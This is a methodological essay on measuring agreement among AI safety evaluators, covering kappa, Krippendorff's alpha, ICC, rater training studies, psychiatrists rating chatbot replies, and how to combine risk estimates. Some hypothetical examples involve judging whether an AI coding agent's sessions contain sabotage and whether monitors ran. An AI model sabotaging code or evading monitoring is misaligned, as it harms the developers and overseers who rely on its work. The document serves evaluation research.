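In safety work, the rare category is usually the one that matters. Artstein describes a text-labelling task in which annotators look for the roughly 200 words, in a source of over 19,000, that signal the renaming of a gene. Two annotators who each picked a completely different 200 would still agree on 98% of the text. Their AC1 would be about 0.98, but their kappa would be just below zero. Two safety evaluators would get the same scores if they flagged outputs as dangerous at that rate and had none in common.

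It helps to report agreement for each category separately, as Kowalska and colleagues do. Agreement on a label is twice the number of items to which both evaluators gave it, divided by the total number of times they used it. For "safe" this is 180/188, or 96%, and for "unsafe" it is 4/12, or 33%. So when one evaluator calls an output unsafe, the other agrees only a third of the time.

If both had called all 100 outputs safe, kappa would be undefined, because its formula would divide zero by zero. This happened with five items in *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, on which all eight raters always agreed. Such agreement is no evidence that the raters would recognise an unsafe output, so organisers should deliberately include some outputs known to be unsafe.

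### Krippendorff's alpha

Safety teams often have more than two raters, a scale instead of two labels, and gaps where somebody skipped an item. Krippendorff's alpha copes with all of these:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement expected if the same ratings were assigned to items at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a different measure of disagreement for each kind of data. With unordered labels, two ratings either match or don't. With numerical ratings, disagreement is the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 3 against a 4.

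Alpha can change considerably depending on whether the calculation takes the order of the rating points into account. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people judged the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale, leaving 41 of the 200 possible ratings blank. Alpha was 0.76 with the order taken into account and 0.48 without it, because most disagreements were by a single point. The higher figure is fairer if one point makes little practical difference, but it overstates agreement if one point separates "release" from "block".

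Hayes and Krippendorff also object that kappa can rise when raters disagree systematically. Say two evaluators agree that 30 outputs are safe and 30 are unsafe, but disagree about another 40. If each calls 20 of the disputed outputs unsafe, kappa is 0.20. If one calls all 40 unsafe, she is consistently stricter than her colleague, yet kappa rises to 0.31 because chance agreement falls when raters use the labels at different rates. Alpha is 0.20 in both cases.

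Alpha is just as sensitive to rare categories, however. For the 100 outputs in the table it is 0.29, the same as kappa.

### A rater who is always one point stricter

Researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC) for numerical ratings. It is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the items. It has two main versions:

$$\mathrm{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}, \qquad \mathrm{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

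Each $\sigma^2$ is a variance. The one for raters measures how much their average ratings differ, that is, how much stricter some are than others. The consistency version leaves this variance out, and the absolute agreement version includes it.

Suppose two raters score four answers about household chemicals on the five-point scale from the first section, where 5 is the most dangerous.

| Answer | First rater | Second rater |
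|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 |

The second rater is always one point stricter than the first. They rank the answers identically, so the consistency ICC is 1, but they never give the same score, so percentage agreement is 0% and kappa is −0.23. The absolute agreement ICC is 0.77, which is the variance between answers (1.67) divided by the total variance (2.17), which also includes 0.5 between raters and zero from noise.

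Whether consistency is enough or absolute agreement is needed depends on how the scores are used. If the developer sends only the worst answer to a chemist, both raters pick D, and their difference in strictness does no harm. If no answer may score 5, the first rater clears the model for release and the second blocks it. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same distinction for attractiveness ratings, where consistency is enough for choosing the highest and lowest faces but a predefined cut-off score requires absolute agreement. A manager could not tell even from an absolute ICC of 0.77, which looks respectable, that the raters disagree about the release. She should also check how often their scores fall on the same side of the threshold and whether they would reach the same decision.

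*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both versions, because a consistency ICC well above the absolute one is a sign that some raters are systematically stricter than others. A manager who sees this gap could make the two raters agree by subtracting a point from all the second rater's scores. But the first rater may be the one who is wrong, and only the chemist can determine whether that is so.

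Real raters seldom differ by a constant amount. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) notes that some use only the ends of a scale and others bunch their scores around a few points. The researchers measure separately whether a rater's higher scores go with a greater chance of a real violation, and how well her scores separate violations from everything else. A rater can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, and subtracting a point from all her scores would not help. The researchers decide what counts as a violation from either the labels of raters trained on strict guidelines or the scores of the other crowd raters. A rater who does well has therefore matched other people's judgement, which may be mistaken.

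### Agreement, accuracy and calibration

Hayes and Krippendorff distinguish accuracy from reproducibility, the kind of reliability that all these statistics measure. Reproducibility is how closely evaluators agree with one another, and accuracy is how closely they agree with the correct answer. Calibration is how closely their stated probabilities match how often they are right. Evaluators can have any one of the three without the others.

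Three hypothetical reviewers assess the same 20 claims from safety cases and give each one 95% confidence. All three relied on the developer's summary of its monitoring logs, which left out the nights when the monitor was down. At 95% confidence, they should expect 19 of the claims to be true, but only 14 are. They agree perfectly but are overconfident by 25 percentage points. A fourth reviewer relying on the same summary would probably also give each claim 95%.

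Now suppose Nina and Omar judge whether each of 100 coding sessions by an AI agent contains sabotage. Nina reads the code, and Omar reads the record of what the agent did on the company's network. Each gives a 70% chance of sabotage to 50 sessions, 35 of which contain it, and a 30% chance to the other 50, 15 of which do. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they give the same probability to only 50 sessions, the number expected by chance, so their kappa is zero.

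The two evaluators disagree because they have different evidence, and both kinds are useful. Of the 25 sessions to which both give a 70% chance of sabotage, 23 contain it. Of the 25 to which both give 30%, only 3 do. A manager who dismissed them because their kappa was zero would lose two good evaluators. If she instead told both to read only the code, and to read it in the same way, their kappa would rise to 1, but she would have less evidence about which sessions contain sabotage.

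### From low agreement to unreliable judgements

People often infer from low agreement that the judgements are unreliable. If "unreliable" means only that the result depends on whom the organisation asks, this is true almost by definition. If it means that the judgements are often wrong, the argument needs three premises:

1. The evaluators answer the same question from the same evidence.
2. The question has one correct answer.
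3. The agreement statistic is low because the evaluators often differ, and not just because nearly all the items are alike.

When all three hold, one of two evaluators must be wrong each time they give opposite labels to an output. If they disagree about 40 of 100 outputs, they have made at least 40 errors between them, so their average error rate is at least 20%. High agreement does not show that the error rate is low, because two evaluators who never disagree could both be wrong about every output.

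The first premise fails for Nina and Omar. The second fails when a rubric's writers did not anticipate a case, so that neither a 3 nor a 4 is the right score. The third fails for the 100 outputs, where a kappa of 0.29 can occur with only 8 errors in 200 labels. That kappa is still a good reason to distrust the label "unsafe".

Disagreement is harder to interpret when evaluators give probabilities instead of labels, because evaluators who disagree can both be calibrated. Ana and Ben, from the first section, were both calibrated although they disagreed about every answer they read. Their disagreement showed only that at least one of them, who turned out to be Ana, could have learned more from the evidence.

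The argument is strongest for ratings of single outputs, where both raters read the same text and a specialist could establish the answer. It is weakest for safety cases that an organisation has deliberately given to reviewers with different expertise. Low agreement can still be a practical problem in those cases, because a developer has some reason to complain if one reviewer blocks a release that another would have cleared, even if both reviewers are calibrated.

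### Cut-offs for acceptable agreement

Researchers usually interpret these statistics with a published scale. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently doctors classify broken shoulders, uses the scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, and calls it arbitrary but well recognised. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), in which psychiatrists rated chatbots' answers, uses Cicchetti's scale for the ICC and Krippendorff's for alpha. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses Koo and Li's scale for the ICC.

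| Statistic | Scale | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | Landis and Koch | 0–0.20 slight, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial, above 0.80 almost perfect |
| ICC | Cicchetti | below 0.40 poor, 0.40–0.59 fair, 0.60–0.74 good, 0.75 and above excellent |
| ICC | Koo and Li | below 0.50 poor, 0.50–0.75 moderate, 0.75–0.90 good, above 0.90 excellent |
| Alpha | Krippendorff | below 0.67 questionable, 0.67–0.79 acceptable, 0.80 and above good |

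The scales contradict each other. Cicchetti calls an ICC of 0.45 "fair", while Koo and Li call it "poor". The evaluators' kappa of 0.29 is "fair" in the table, but Zec and colleagues treat anything below 0.4 as a sign of discordance, and cite a different 1977 paper by Landis and Koch for this. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one boundary over another. The 0.8 standard for alpha began as a remark about content analysis, where correlations between hand-coded variables tended not to reach significance if reliability was lower, which has little to do with whether a model is safe to release.

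A fixed cut-off also ignores how much the items differ. Suppose two raters are equally strict and their scores have a noise variance of 0.25. Their ICC is 0.80 on outputs whose true scores have a variance of 1, but 0.50 on more similar outputs with a variance of 0.25, even though the raters are just as careful. An organisation could therefore raise its ICC just by adding some obviously dangerous outputs to the sample.

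Small samples make the labels even less dependable. If the two evaluators had agreed on "unsafe" for two of their eight disputed outputs, one that only the first had called unsafe and one that only the second had, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.54 and the label from "fair" to "moderate". For the newspaper ratings with an alpha of 0.76, Hayes and Krippendorff estimate a 95% chance that the true alpha is below 0.80 and a 1% chance that it is below 0.70, so the data fail a common-sense standard of 0.80 but pass one of 0.70. They judge reliability by whether the remaining disagreement is tolerable, and consider it irrelevant whether agreement is significantly better than chance, though many researchers test for that.

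How much agreement is enough depends on the use, as *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* says of kappa. An organisation can decide by looking at what the evaluators disagreed on. The two evaluators each flagged 6 of the 100 outputs as unsafe but agreed on only 2 of these, so either of them working alone would have passed 4 that the other thought unsafe. A developer might accept that for advice about household cleaners but not for instructions on growing a pathogen, although kappa would be 0.29 in both cases.

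## Why trained evaluators still disagree

A low kappa or intraclass correlation shows that evaluators disagree, but not why, and the remedy depends on the reason. Training helps an evaluator who has misunderstood the scale. If two evaluators understand the scale but disagree about what a chatbot should do for a suicidal user, more training may only teach them to give the same score without resolving their disagreement.

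Some disagreement comes from inattention. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, point out that evaluators disagree even on simple labelling tasks, because people lose concentration and instructions have gaps. An organisation can measure inattention by mixing thirty outputs from the first week, unannounced, into the fourth week's work. An evaluator who often contradicts her own earlier ratings will contradict her colleagues' too, so it makes sense to run this check before looking for deeper causes.

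### Four causes of disagreement

Suppose several raters use the five-point scale from the first section, on which 5 means workable instructions for making a toxic gas.

Two trained evaluators may see the same danger in an answer but use the scale differently, so one gives it a 3 and the other a 4. In that case they rank answers alike, but one evaluator's scores are higher on average or more spread out. The natural remedy is to give evaluators anchor examples, which are real answers that the rubric's writers have already scored, one for each point on the scale, so that a 4 means "about as dangerous as the example scored 4".

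An unclear rubric produces disagreement concentrated in particular kinds of case. For example, an answer might name two cleaners that release a toxic gas when mixed, but present this as a warning. Some raters give it a 1 because it is safety advice, and others give it a 3 because it names the ingredients. If both groups can quote the rubric to support their score, its writers need to rewrite the criterion, perhaps by telling raters to score what a reader could do with the answer, whatever its tone. Discussing the case with current raters is not enough, because new recruits will not have heard the discussion.

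Raters may also have different evidence or skill. A chemist might give a 2 to an answer that everyone else gives a 4, because she knows the mixture is harmless. These ratings converge once people share what they know, and where there is ground truth, one side turns out to be right more often. The organisation should collect independent ratings first, then share the evidence and let people revise. If the others lack skill and not just information, it should teach them some chemistry or leave those answers to the chemist.

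Finally, raters can have different values or professional standards. One may believe that adults are entitled to any information printed on a product label, and another that a chatbot should withhold it whenever a child could be asking. They still disagree after reading the same evidence and agreeing on what the rubric means. A good test is to have each rate twenty answers by the other's standard. If they can reproduce each other's scores, a misunderstanding isn't causing the disagreement. The organisation should then report the two sets of scores separately and decide openly which standard to follow.

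| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different use of the scale | Same ranking, different averages or spread | Anchor examples |
| Unclear rubric | Disagreement bunches around certain cases, and both sides can quote the rubric | Rewritten criteria |
| Different evidence or skill | Ratings converge when people share what they know | Shared evidence, teaching or a specialist |
| Different values or standards | Each can reproduce the other's scores but rejects them | Separate reporting |

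Many disputes have several causes, and trying the easier remedies helps to tell these causes apart. If evaluators still disagree after seeing good anchor examples, differences in how they used the scale were not the only cause.

### What alignment sessions achieve

Organisations often respond to all four causes with a rater alignment session. Intelligence analysis provides some evidence of how well these sessions work. Besides its rules on likelihood and confidence, ODNI's Directive 203 sets nine standards for good analysis, such as describing sources properly, considering alternatives and arguing clearly. ODNI staff grade intelligence reports against these standards using a rubric with four levels for most criteria, from "poor" to "excellent".

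*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) tested whether people apply a slightly simplified version of this rubric consistently. The raters were postgraduates who knew about marking with rubrics but had never seen this one. In one experiment, raters studied the rubric for about half an hour and then worked alone. In the other, new raters also spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on marks for a sample report. The scores are totals out of 24.

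| | No session | 45-minute session |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 41 | 36 |
| Reports | 27 | 13 |
| Intraclass correlation, average of three raters | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.33 to 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.89 |
| Correlation with experienced evaluators' scores | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Average gap between two raters | 5.4 points | 4.1 points |

The session seems to have doubled agreement, but the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The design also favoured the session, because people who had practised together then rated the same report. If discussion had made a group lenient, all its members would have given their report a high score, and this would have counted in the statistic as a real difference between reports. The researchers had also picked the 13 reports that produced the least agreement in the first experiment, and agreement on such reports tends to rise the next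 time anyway. This probably mattered less, since the average gap on those reports had been 5.6 points, hardly worse than on the full set. The session probably did some good, because the raters' scores also moved closer to those of the experienced evaluators, which shared leniency cannot easily explain.

After training, raters agreed more about how reports handled uncertainty, alternatives, implications and visual material. They still disagreed substantially about the description of sources, the accuracy of judgements and the quality of the logic, which are arguably what matters most. Spotting a bad inference is a skill that people do not acquire by agreeing on what "logical" means.

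In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) gave a longer, two-hour session to 15 raters who had research degrees in the humanities or were studying for them. In groups of three, the raters agreed on marks for a sample report, compared these with the other groups' marks and settled the differences. They repeated this with two more reports, and by the end they seemed to share an understanding of the rubric. Then they spent four days rating the same 64 reports separately.

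The intraclass correlation for a single rater was only 0.37. For the average of three raters it was 0.61, about the same as after the 45-minute session. Raters can therefore still disagree this much after they appear to have reached a consensus. Everyone attended the session, so the study cannot show how much it helped. The reports were about puzzles that came with all the necessary information, so differences in evidence are very unlikely to explain the disagreement.

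Leaving out the rubric's criterion on visual information raised the figure for three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters would have.

The rubric has other faults that a training session cannot fix. One criterion covers sources, data and methodologies together, so raters have no obvious mark to give a report that describes its sources carefully but never mentions its method. Considering alternatives and arguing clearly are separate criteria, but they are largely the same activity when an analyst is looking for the best explanation of some evidence. A tired rater can also reward a report for labelling its assumptions without checking whether it lists the important ones.

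Adding up the marks makes matters worse because it treats every criterion as equally important. A report that is excellent on everything else gets 21 out of 24 whether it fails on logic or on charts. In their 2018 study, Marcoci and colleagues also tried a stricter system, in which a report earned the top grade only if it was excellent on five criteria and at least good on the other three. The intraclass correlation without a session then fell from 0.29 to about zero, even though the raters' marks were the same. An organisation that reports how well its raters agree should therefore also say how it turned their marks into an overall score.

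### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Training sessions may also fail because raters have different professional standards. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 messages that a troubled user might send to a chatbot about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. They collected a reply to each message from four language models, 360 in all. Three certified psychiatrists attended a 90-minute alignment session, where they reviewed the rubric, practised on examples and discussed their discrepancies. The psychiatrists then independently rated every reply on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it.

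| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Average, A | Average, B | Average, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
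| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight correlations count as "poor" on Cicchetti's scale. This may be partly because the replies were fairly similar. For example, most scored near the safe end of the scale for severity of harm, so the psychiatrists had few dangerous replies to distinguish from safe ones.

For boundaries and disclaimers, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which is worse than chance. Alpha can be negative just because one rater is consistently stricter, so it need not mean, as Jafari and colleagues take it to, that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. If three raters gave all 360 replies a 4, a 4 and a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no rater's scores rose as another's fell. The real scores were fairly close to this pattern. For boundaries, C gave a 2 to 332 of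 the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 to which A gave a 4.

Disagreement was especially high on suicide and self-harm. On average, a psychiatrist's score differed from the group's mean by 0.60 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.60 for replies that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but modest. Even on ADHD, the typical disagreement was about as large as when two psychiatrists give a score of 4 and the third gives a 3, which is an average deviation of 0.44.

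The psychiatrists' disagreements also varied with the model that had written the reply. They disagreed most about boundaries when rating GPT-5 and most about severity of harm when rating Claude 4 Sonnet. An organisation that has measured its raters' agreement on one model should therefore measure it again when they rate another.

The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A always asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed those that would not. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and worried about replies so cold that the person would close the chat. C emphasised culture and how little information a chatbot has about its user's circumstances. C therefore gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply included a reminder that it came from an AI and not a professional. A thought it was enough for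 a reply to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy.

All three had doubts about the task itself. A pointed out that a reassuring reply might feel helpful now but delay treatment for years. B said that raters had to imagine who was receiving the reply, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

### Is the disagreement principled?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that better training would not resolve the psychiatrists' disagreement, because their clinical philosophies are coherent but incompatible. They note that the psychiatrists had already attended a training session, and argue that a longer one might have produced conformity instead of independent judgement. They also think the interviews revealed different standards rather than confusion about the rubric. Finally, they say that settling disputes by discussion assumes there is a correct answer to find,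 and B said that no objective test exists for a good response.

Each of the three philosophies had only one rater, so nobody can separate a philosophy's effect from that rater's individual habits. To show that philosophies matter, several safety-first psychiatrists would have to agree with each other more than with culturally oriented ones. Nobody rated the same reply twice either, so some of the disagreement could come from raters' own inconsistency.

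The interviews are weaker evidence than they seem, because they took place after the rating and the researchers used them specifically to explain the statistical patterns. Most people can give a coherent reason for what they have already done. The paper also seems to make a mistake about C. It concludes that C considered the replies more harmful than the others did, because C gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm. But a 5 for severity on the rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C seems to have found the replies the least harmful, unless C read the scale upside down, which is the kind of error that training can fix.

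Part of the dispute about boundaries comes from a gap in the rubric. A 2 is for a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 is for one that states its role clearly and recommends professional care when warranted. A reply that has no disclaimer but does not overstep fits neither description. C apparently leaned toward one score for such replies and A toward the other. Another sentence in the rubric covering this case might have removed most of the difference between them.

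Whoever wrote that sentence would still have to decide whether an AI must always say what it is, and A and C have different professional standards on this. So the paper is right that there is a question of values here. But the ratings need not diverge, because people can apply a rule they would not have chosen.

Different values are a poor explanation for disagreements about how likely harm is, because that question has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it. The rubric defines each score as a range of probabilities that the user will act on harmful content, such as 1% to 20% for a 4 and 21% to 50% for a 3. If B imagined an isolated teenager and A imagined an adult with a supportive family, they were judging from different assumptions, and the organisers could have prevented this by describing the user.

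The study did not try a longer session, so the claim that one would not help is untested. According to the paper's limitations section, a better session might address some differences in philosophy, but the paper's conclusion rules this out. A fairer test would first fix the boundaries criterion and describe each user. Researchers could then ask at least a dozen psychiatrists to state their priorities, randomly assign them to a 90-minute session or a full day, and have them rate some replies twice. Any disagreement that remained after the full day would be much more likely to be principled.

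### Different groups, different scores

Evaluators' standards also differ for reasons other than professional training. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes a dataset that Lora Aroyo and colleagues created because much of the work on AI safety had neglected how perceptions of safety vary between populations. According to *SimBench* (2025), one part of the dataset contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad reply. The last reply in each was judged by raters from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India, with an average of 72 responses per question. In one conversation, the user confirms that they are fine, and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it. Raters had to say whether this reply was unsafe for any reason.

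The ratings cover harm, bias, misinformation, politics and violations of safety policy. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) explains that the dataset treats differences of opinion as diversity, not bias. Jafari and colleagues report that the dataset's creators found substantial disagreement, which raters' demographic characteristics helped to predict.

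With 72 raters, researchers can tell a divided public from a few careless people. If half the population considers a reply unsafe, the proportion of raters who say so has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. With three raters, the standard error is 29 points, so a two-to-one vote could come from a population with almost any split of opinion.

Mishra and colleagues applied the two measures from the last section to groups of raters in two datasets other than DICES. Their main dataset consists of AI-generated images that crowd raters scored from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). The researchers divided these raters into 30 groups by age, gender and ethnicity. Trained raters who followed detailed guidelines had also labelled each image safe or unsafe.

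One measure, the monotonic precision area, shows whether each step up the scale means something. Let $p_s$ be the proportion of images with score $s$ that are violations according to the reference labels. On this five-point scale, if a group uses every score,

$$\mathrm{MPA} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{s=1}^{4}\sum_{i=0}^{s-1}\left(p_s - \max_{j\le i}\,p_j\right)$$

with negative results counted as zero. Suppose that the proportions for one group, from score 0 to score 4, are 5%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. Its MPA is 0.73. Another group's proportions are 5%, 30%, 30%, 30% and 90%, which gives 0.57. The second group's extreme scores are informative, but a 3 from its members means no more than a 1.

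The other measure is the weighted recall area:

$$\mathrm{WRA} = \sum_{s=0}^{4} P(\text{score} < s \mid \text{safe}) \times P(\text{score} = s \mid \text{violation})$$

This is the chance that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe image, with ties counting as failures.

Measured against the trained raters' labels, Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest MPA, but their WRA was similar to that of other groups. On sexual images, for example, Latinx raters had an MPA of 0.34 and a WRA of 0.62, compared with 0.45 and 0.64 for white raters. The two groups were about equally good at telling violations from safe images, but the Latinx raters' finer distinctions matched the guidelines less closely.

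When the researchers used the other crowd raters' scores as the reference, Black groups did worst on both measures, although they had not stood out when judged by the guidelines. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines captured what historically marginalised groups see as violations, whereas the crowd's collective judgement did not. Their measures cannot test this explanation, but they show that a group may look insensitive to severity only because of whose opinion counts as correct. The second dataset contained 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity. The reference was again the other raters' scores, and groups for whom religion was important had a lower MPA.

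However, demographic groups explain only a small part of the disagreement. In the image data, knowing a rater's ethnicity helps very little in predicting how they will score a particular image. Agreement ranged from 0.23 to 0.27 within an ethnic group, and from 0.23 to 0.25 with people outside it. Latinx raters agreed with each other no more than with everyone else.

The two measures can help in choosing a remedy. If a group scores badly on both, Mishra and colleagues recommend checking its scores and the reference labels on a small set of items with known answers, and perhaps revising the instructions. If only the MPA is low, the raters may be neglecting part of the scale. The researchers warn against using the measures to exclude groups.

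### Error to remove or information to keep

Many organisations treat disagreement as error, so they take the majority's label or have raters discuss an item until they agree. Fairness to developers is one good reason to do this. Another is that a model trained on many careless labels learns to repeat their errors. The intelligence studies also suggest that practising together or removing a bad criterion resolves some disagreement.

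The opposing view is that disagreement is often informative. Psychiatrist A's average score for boundaries was 3.82 and C's was 2.13, so a compromise score of about 3 would represent a policy that neither supports. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their priorities beforehand and reporting the scores separately for each approach. They also want high disagreement to make the system behave more cautiously or to trigger human review. That last recommendation is sensible on either view, because a reply that divides three psychiatrists needs another look whether they disagree because of their philosophies or because they are tired.

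Kraus and Kroll try to separate error from reasonable disagreement by sorting tasks into three categories from earlier research. Some tasks concern things anyone can observe, such as how often a name appears in a document, and disagreement about these is error. Some concern patterns that a good guideline can define but that leave room for reasonable disagreement, such as what an ambiguous photograph shows. Others, such as identifying sexist language, depend on people's own beliefs and experience, so the spread of answers is a result worth keeping. Even then, they object to keeping every label, because some will always be mistakes. They recommend practice rounds and small pilot studies to find out which disagreements go away when the instructions improve.

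Pushing raters to agree can make their judgements less accurate. Researchers who classified violence on television worked so hard on consistency that their raters agreed very well but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have classified the two shows that way.

Much of safety evaluation falls into the first two categories. Evaluators can check logs to see whether a monitor ran on every change, and use seeded items to find out who is better at recognising sabotage. An evaluator who calls a disagreement about such questions "principled" is excusing herself from finding out who is wrong. B's remark about blood tests shows that the quality of a reply is hard to measure, but not that every question about it is a matter of opinion. A trial could establish, as a matter of fact, whether one kind of reply leads more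 people to seek help than another. Whether a chatbot should keep reminding people that it is an AI, even if some of them then stop talking to it, depends partly on what one values.

### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

Pairwise comparisons can also reduce disagreement. Instead of scoring each answer, the rater sees two answers and says which is more dangerous. The two raters in the last section who always differed by one point would agree on every comparison, because they ranked the four answers in the same order.

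Analysts usually convert such choices into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a strength $\theta$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

Only the difference between two strengths matters, so adding a point to every strength changes nothing. A rater's strictness therefore doesn't affect the result. For the same reason, comparisons alone cannot show whether a model is safe enough to release, since the better of two answers may still be unacceptable.

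Developers already train chatbots on comparisons, usually by asking people which of two replies they prefer. Jafari and colleagues warn that disagreement like that among their psychiatrists undermines such training, but the psychiatrists gave scores instead of comparing replies. C's habit of giving nearly everything a 2 for boundaries would do no harm in a comparison if C could still say which of two replies was better. Nobody knows whether C would have chosen the same replies as A.

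Comparisons do not remove the other causes of disagreement. B might prefer a warm reply without a disclaimer, while C prefers a cold one with a disclaimer. If a rubric does not say whether "dangerous" refers to the severity of harm or its likelihood, raters will disagree about pairs as well. But comparisons help diagnose disagreement, because raters who agree about pairs but not scores differ only in how they use the scale. Similarly, when a group gives violations and safe images the same score, Mishra and colleagues suggest comparing the images in pairs to see whether they are really hard to tell apart.

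The main drawback of comparing replies in pairs is the amount of work. The 360 replies form 64,620 pairs, and even an efficient method would need about 2,500 comparisons to rank them completely, compared with 360 ratings for each factor. An organisation that needs only a release decision can instead have specialists choose a reply that is just acceptable as an anchor, then ask raters whether each new reply is more dangerous than the anchor. This takes one comparison per reply and gives a clear threshold. If the specialists cannot agree on the anchor, their standards differ, and that difference should be settled before rating begins.

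## Combining the judgements of several evaluators

Many disagreements between evaluators are about facts, such as how likely a model is to cause an incident, and on these a group can be better calibrated than any of its members. Averaging their judgements cannot, however, settle a disagreement about values.

Averaging several evaluators' confidence levels can remove their overconfidence without any training. Suppose three evaluators judge whether transcripts contain sabotage, and half of the transcripts do. Each evaluator is right 80% of the time but always claims to be 99% sure, so each is overconfident by 19 points. If they make their mistakes independently, all three agree on 52% of the transcripts and are right about 98.5% of those, so their average confidence of 99% is almost exactly right. On the rest they split two to one, and the average gives the majority's answer 66%, which is too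 low because the majority is right 80% of the time.

Now suppose the evaluators all make the same mistakes, perhaps because they rely on the same faulty summary. Averaging reduces overconfidence only when evaluators disagree, and these evaluators always agree, so the average is always 99% even though they are still right only 80% of the time.

Most groups fall somewhere in between. If each evaluator's errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and average zero, and any two evaluators' errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average of $n$ evaluators has variance

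$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Adding evaluators shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of 0.5, fifty evaluators are worth about two independent ones.

### Three estimates of one risk

Rosa, Sam and Wei assess the internal coding model from the first section. They put the chance that it causes a serious incident before the end of 2027 at 2%, 5% and 40% respectively. Their manager could combine these numbers in several ways. The last two columns show what happens if one evaluator gives a more extreme answer.

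| Rule | Result | If Rosa says 0.02% | If Wei says 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Average | 16% | 15% | 32% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 8% | 2% | 18% |

If the incident would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $50 million using the median and about $157 million using the average, so the choice between them could decide whether an expensive safeguard is worthwhile.

The median doesn't reflect how extreme an estimate is. That suits a panel whose extreme estimates are usually mistakes, but if Wei knows something the others don't, the median loses that information. Wei's estimate contributes 13 of the average's 16 points. The average is right if the manager thinks one of the three evaluators has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that person.

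For the geometric mean of the odds, the manager converts each probability to odds, multiplies the three together, takes the cube root and converts back:

$$\left(\frac{0.02}{0.98}\times\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\frac{0.40}{0.60}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.089, \qquad \frac{0.089}{1.089} \approx 8\%$$

This rule assumes that all three have much the same evidence and differ by random factors in how strongly they read it. Its sensitivity to careless estimates near zero, shown in the third column, is a serious drawback when estimating the probability of a catastrophe. A single 0% makes the result 0%, whatever the other estimates are.

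No averaging rule can remove an error that everyone shares. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, a review of expert judgement in safety engineering, explain that averaging helps when the estimates bracket the truth, with some too high and others too low. If the true risk is 10%, Rosa, Sam and Wei are wrong by 14 points on average, but the average of their estimates is wrong by only 6. If the true risk is 1%, all three are too high, and both their average error and the error of their averaged estimate are 14.7 points. In that case, the manager can expect averaging to do no better than picking one estimate at random. She can't tell which situation she is in, and Rae and Alexander warn that trying to correct for a suspected shared bias can make the error much larger.

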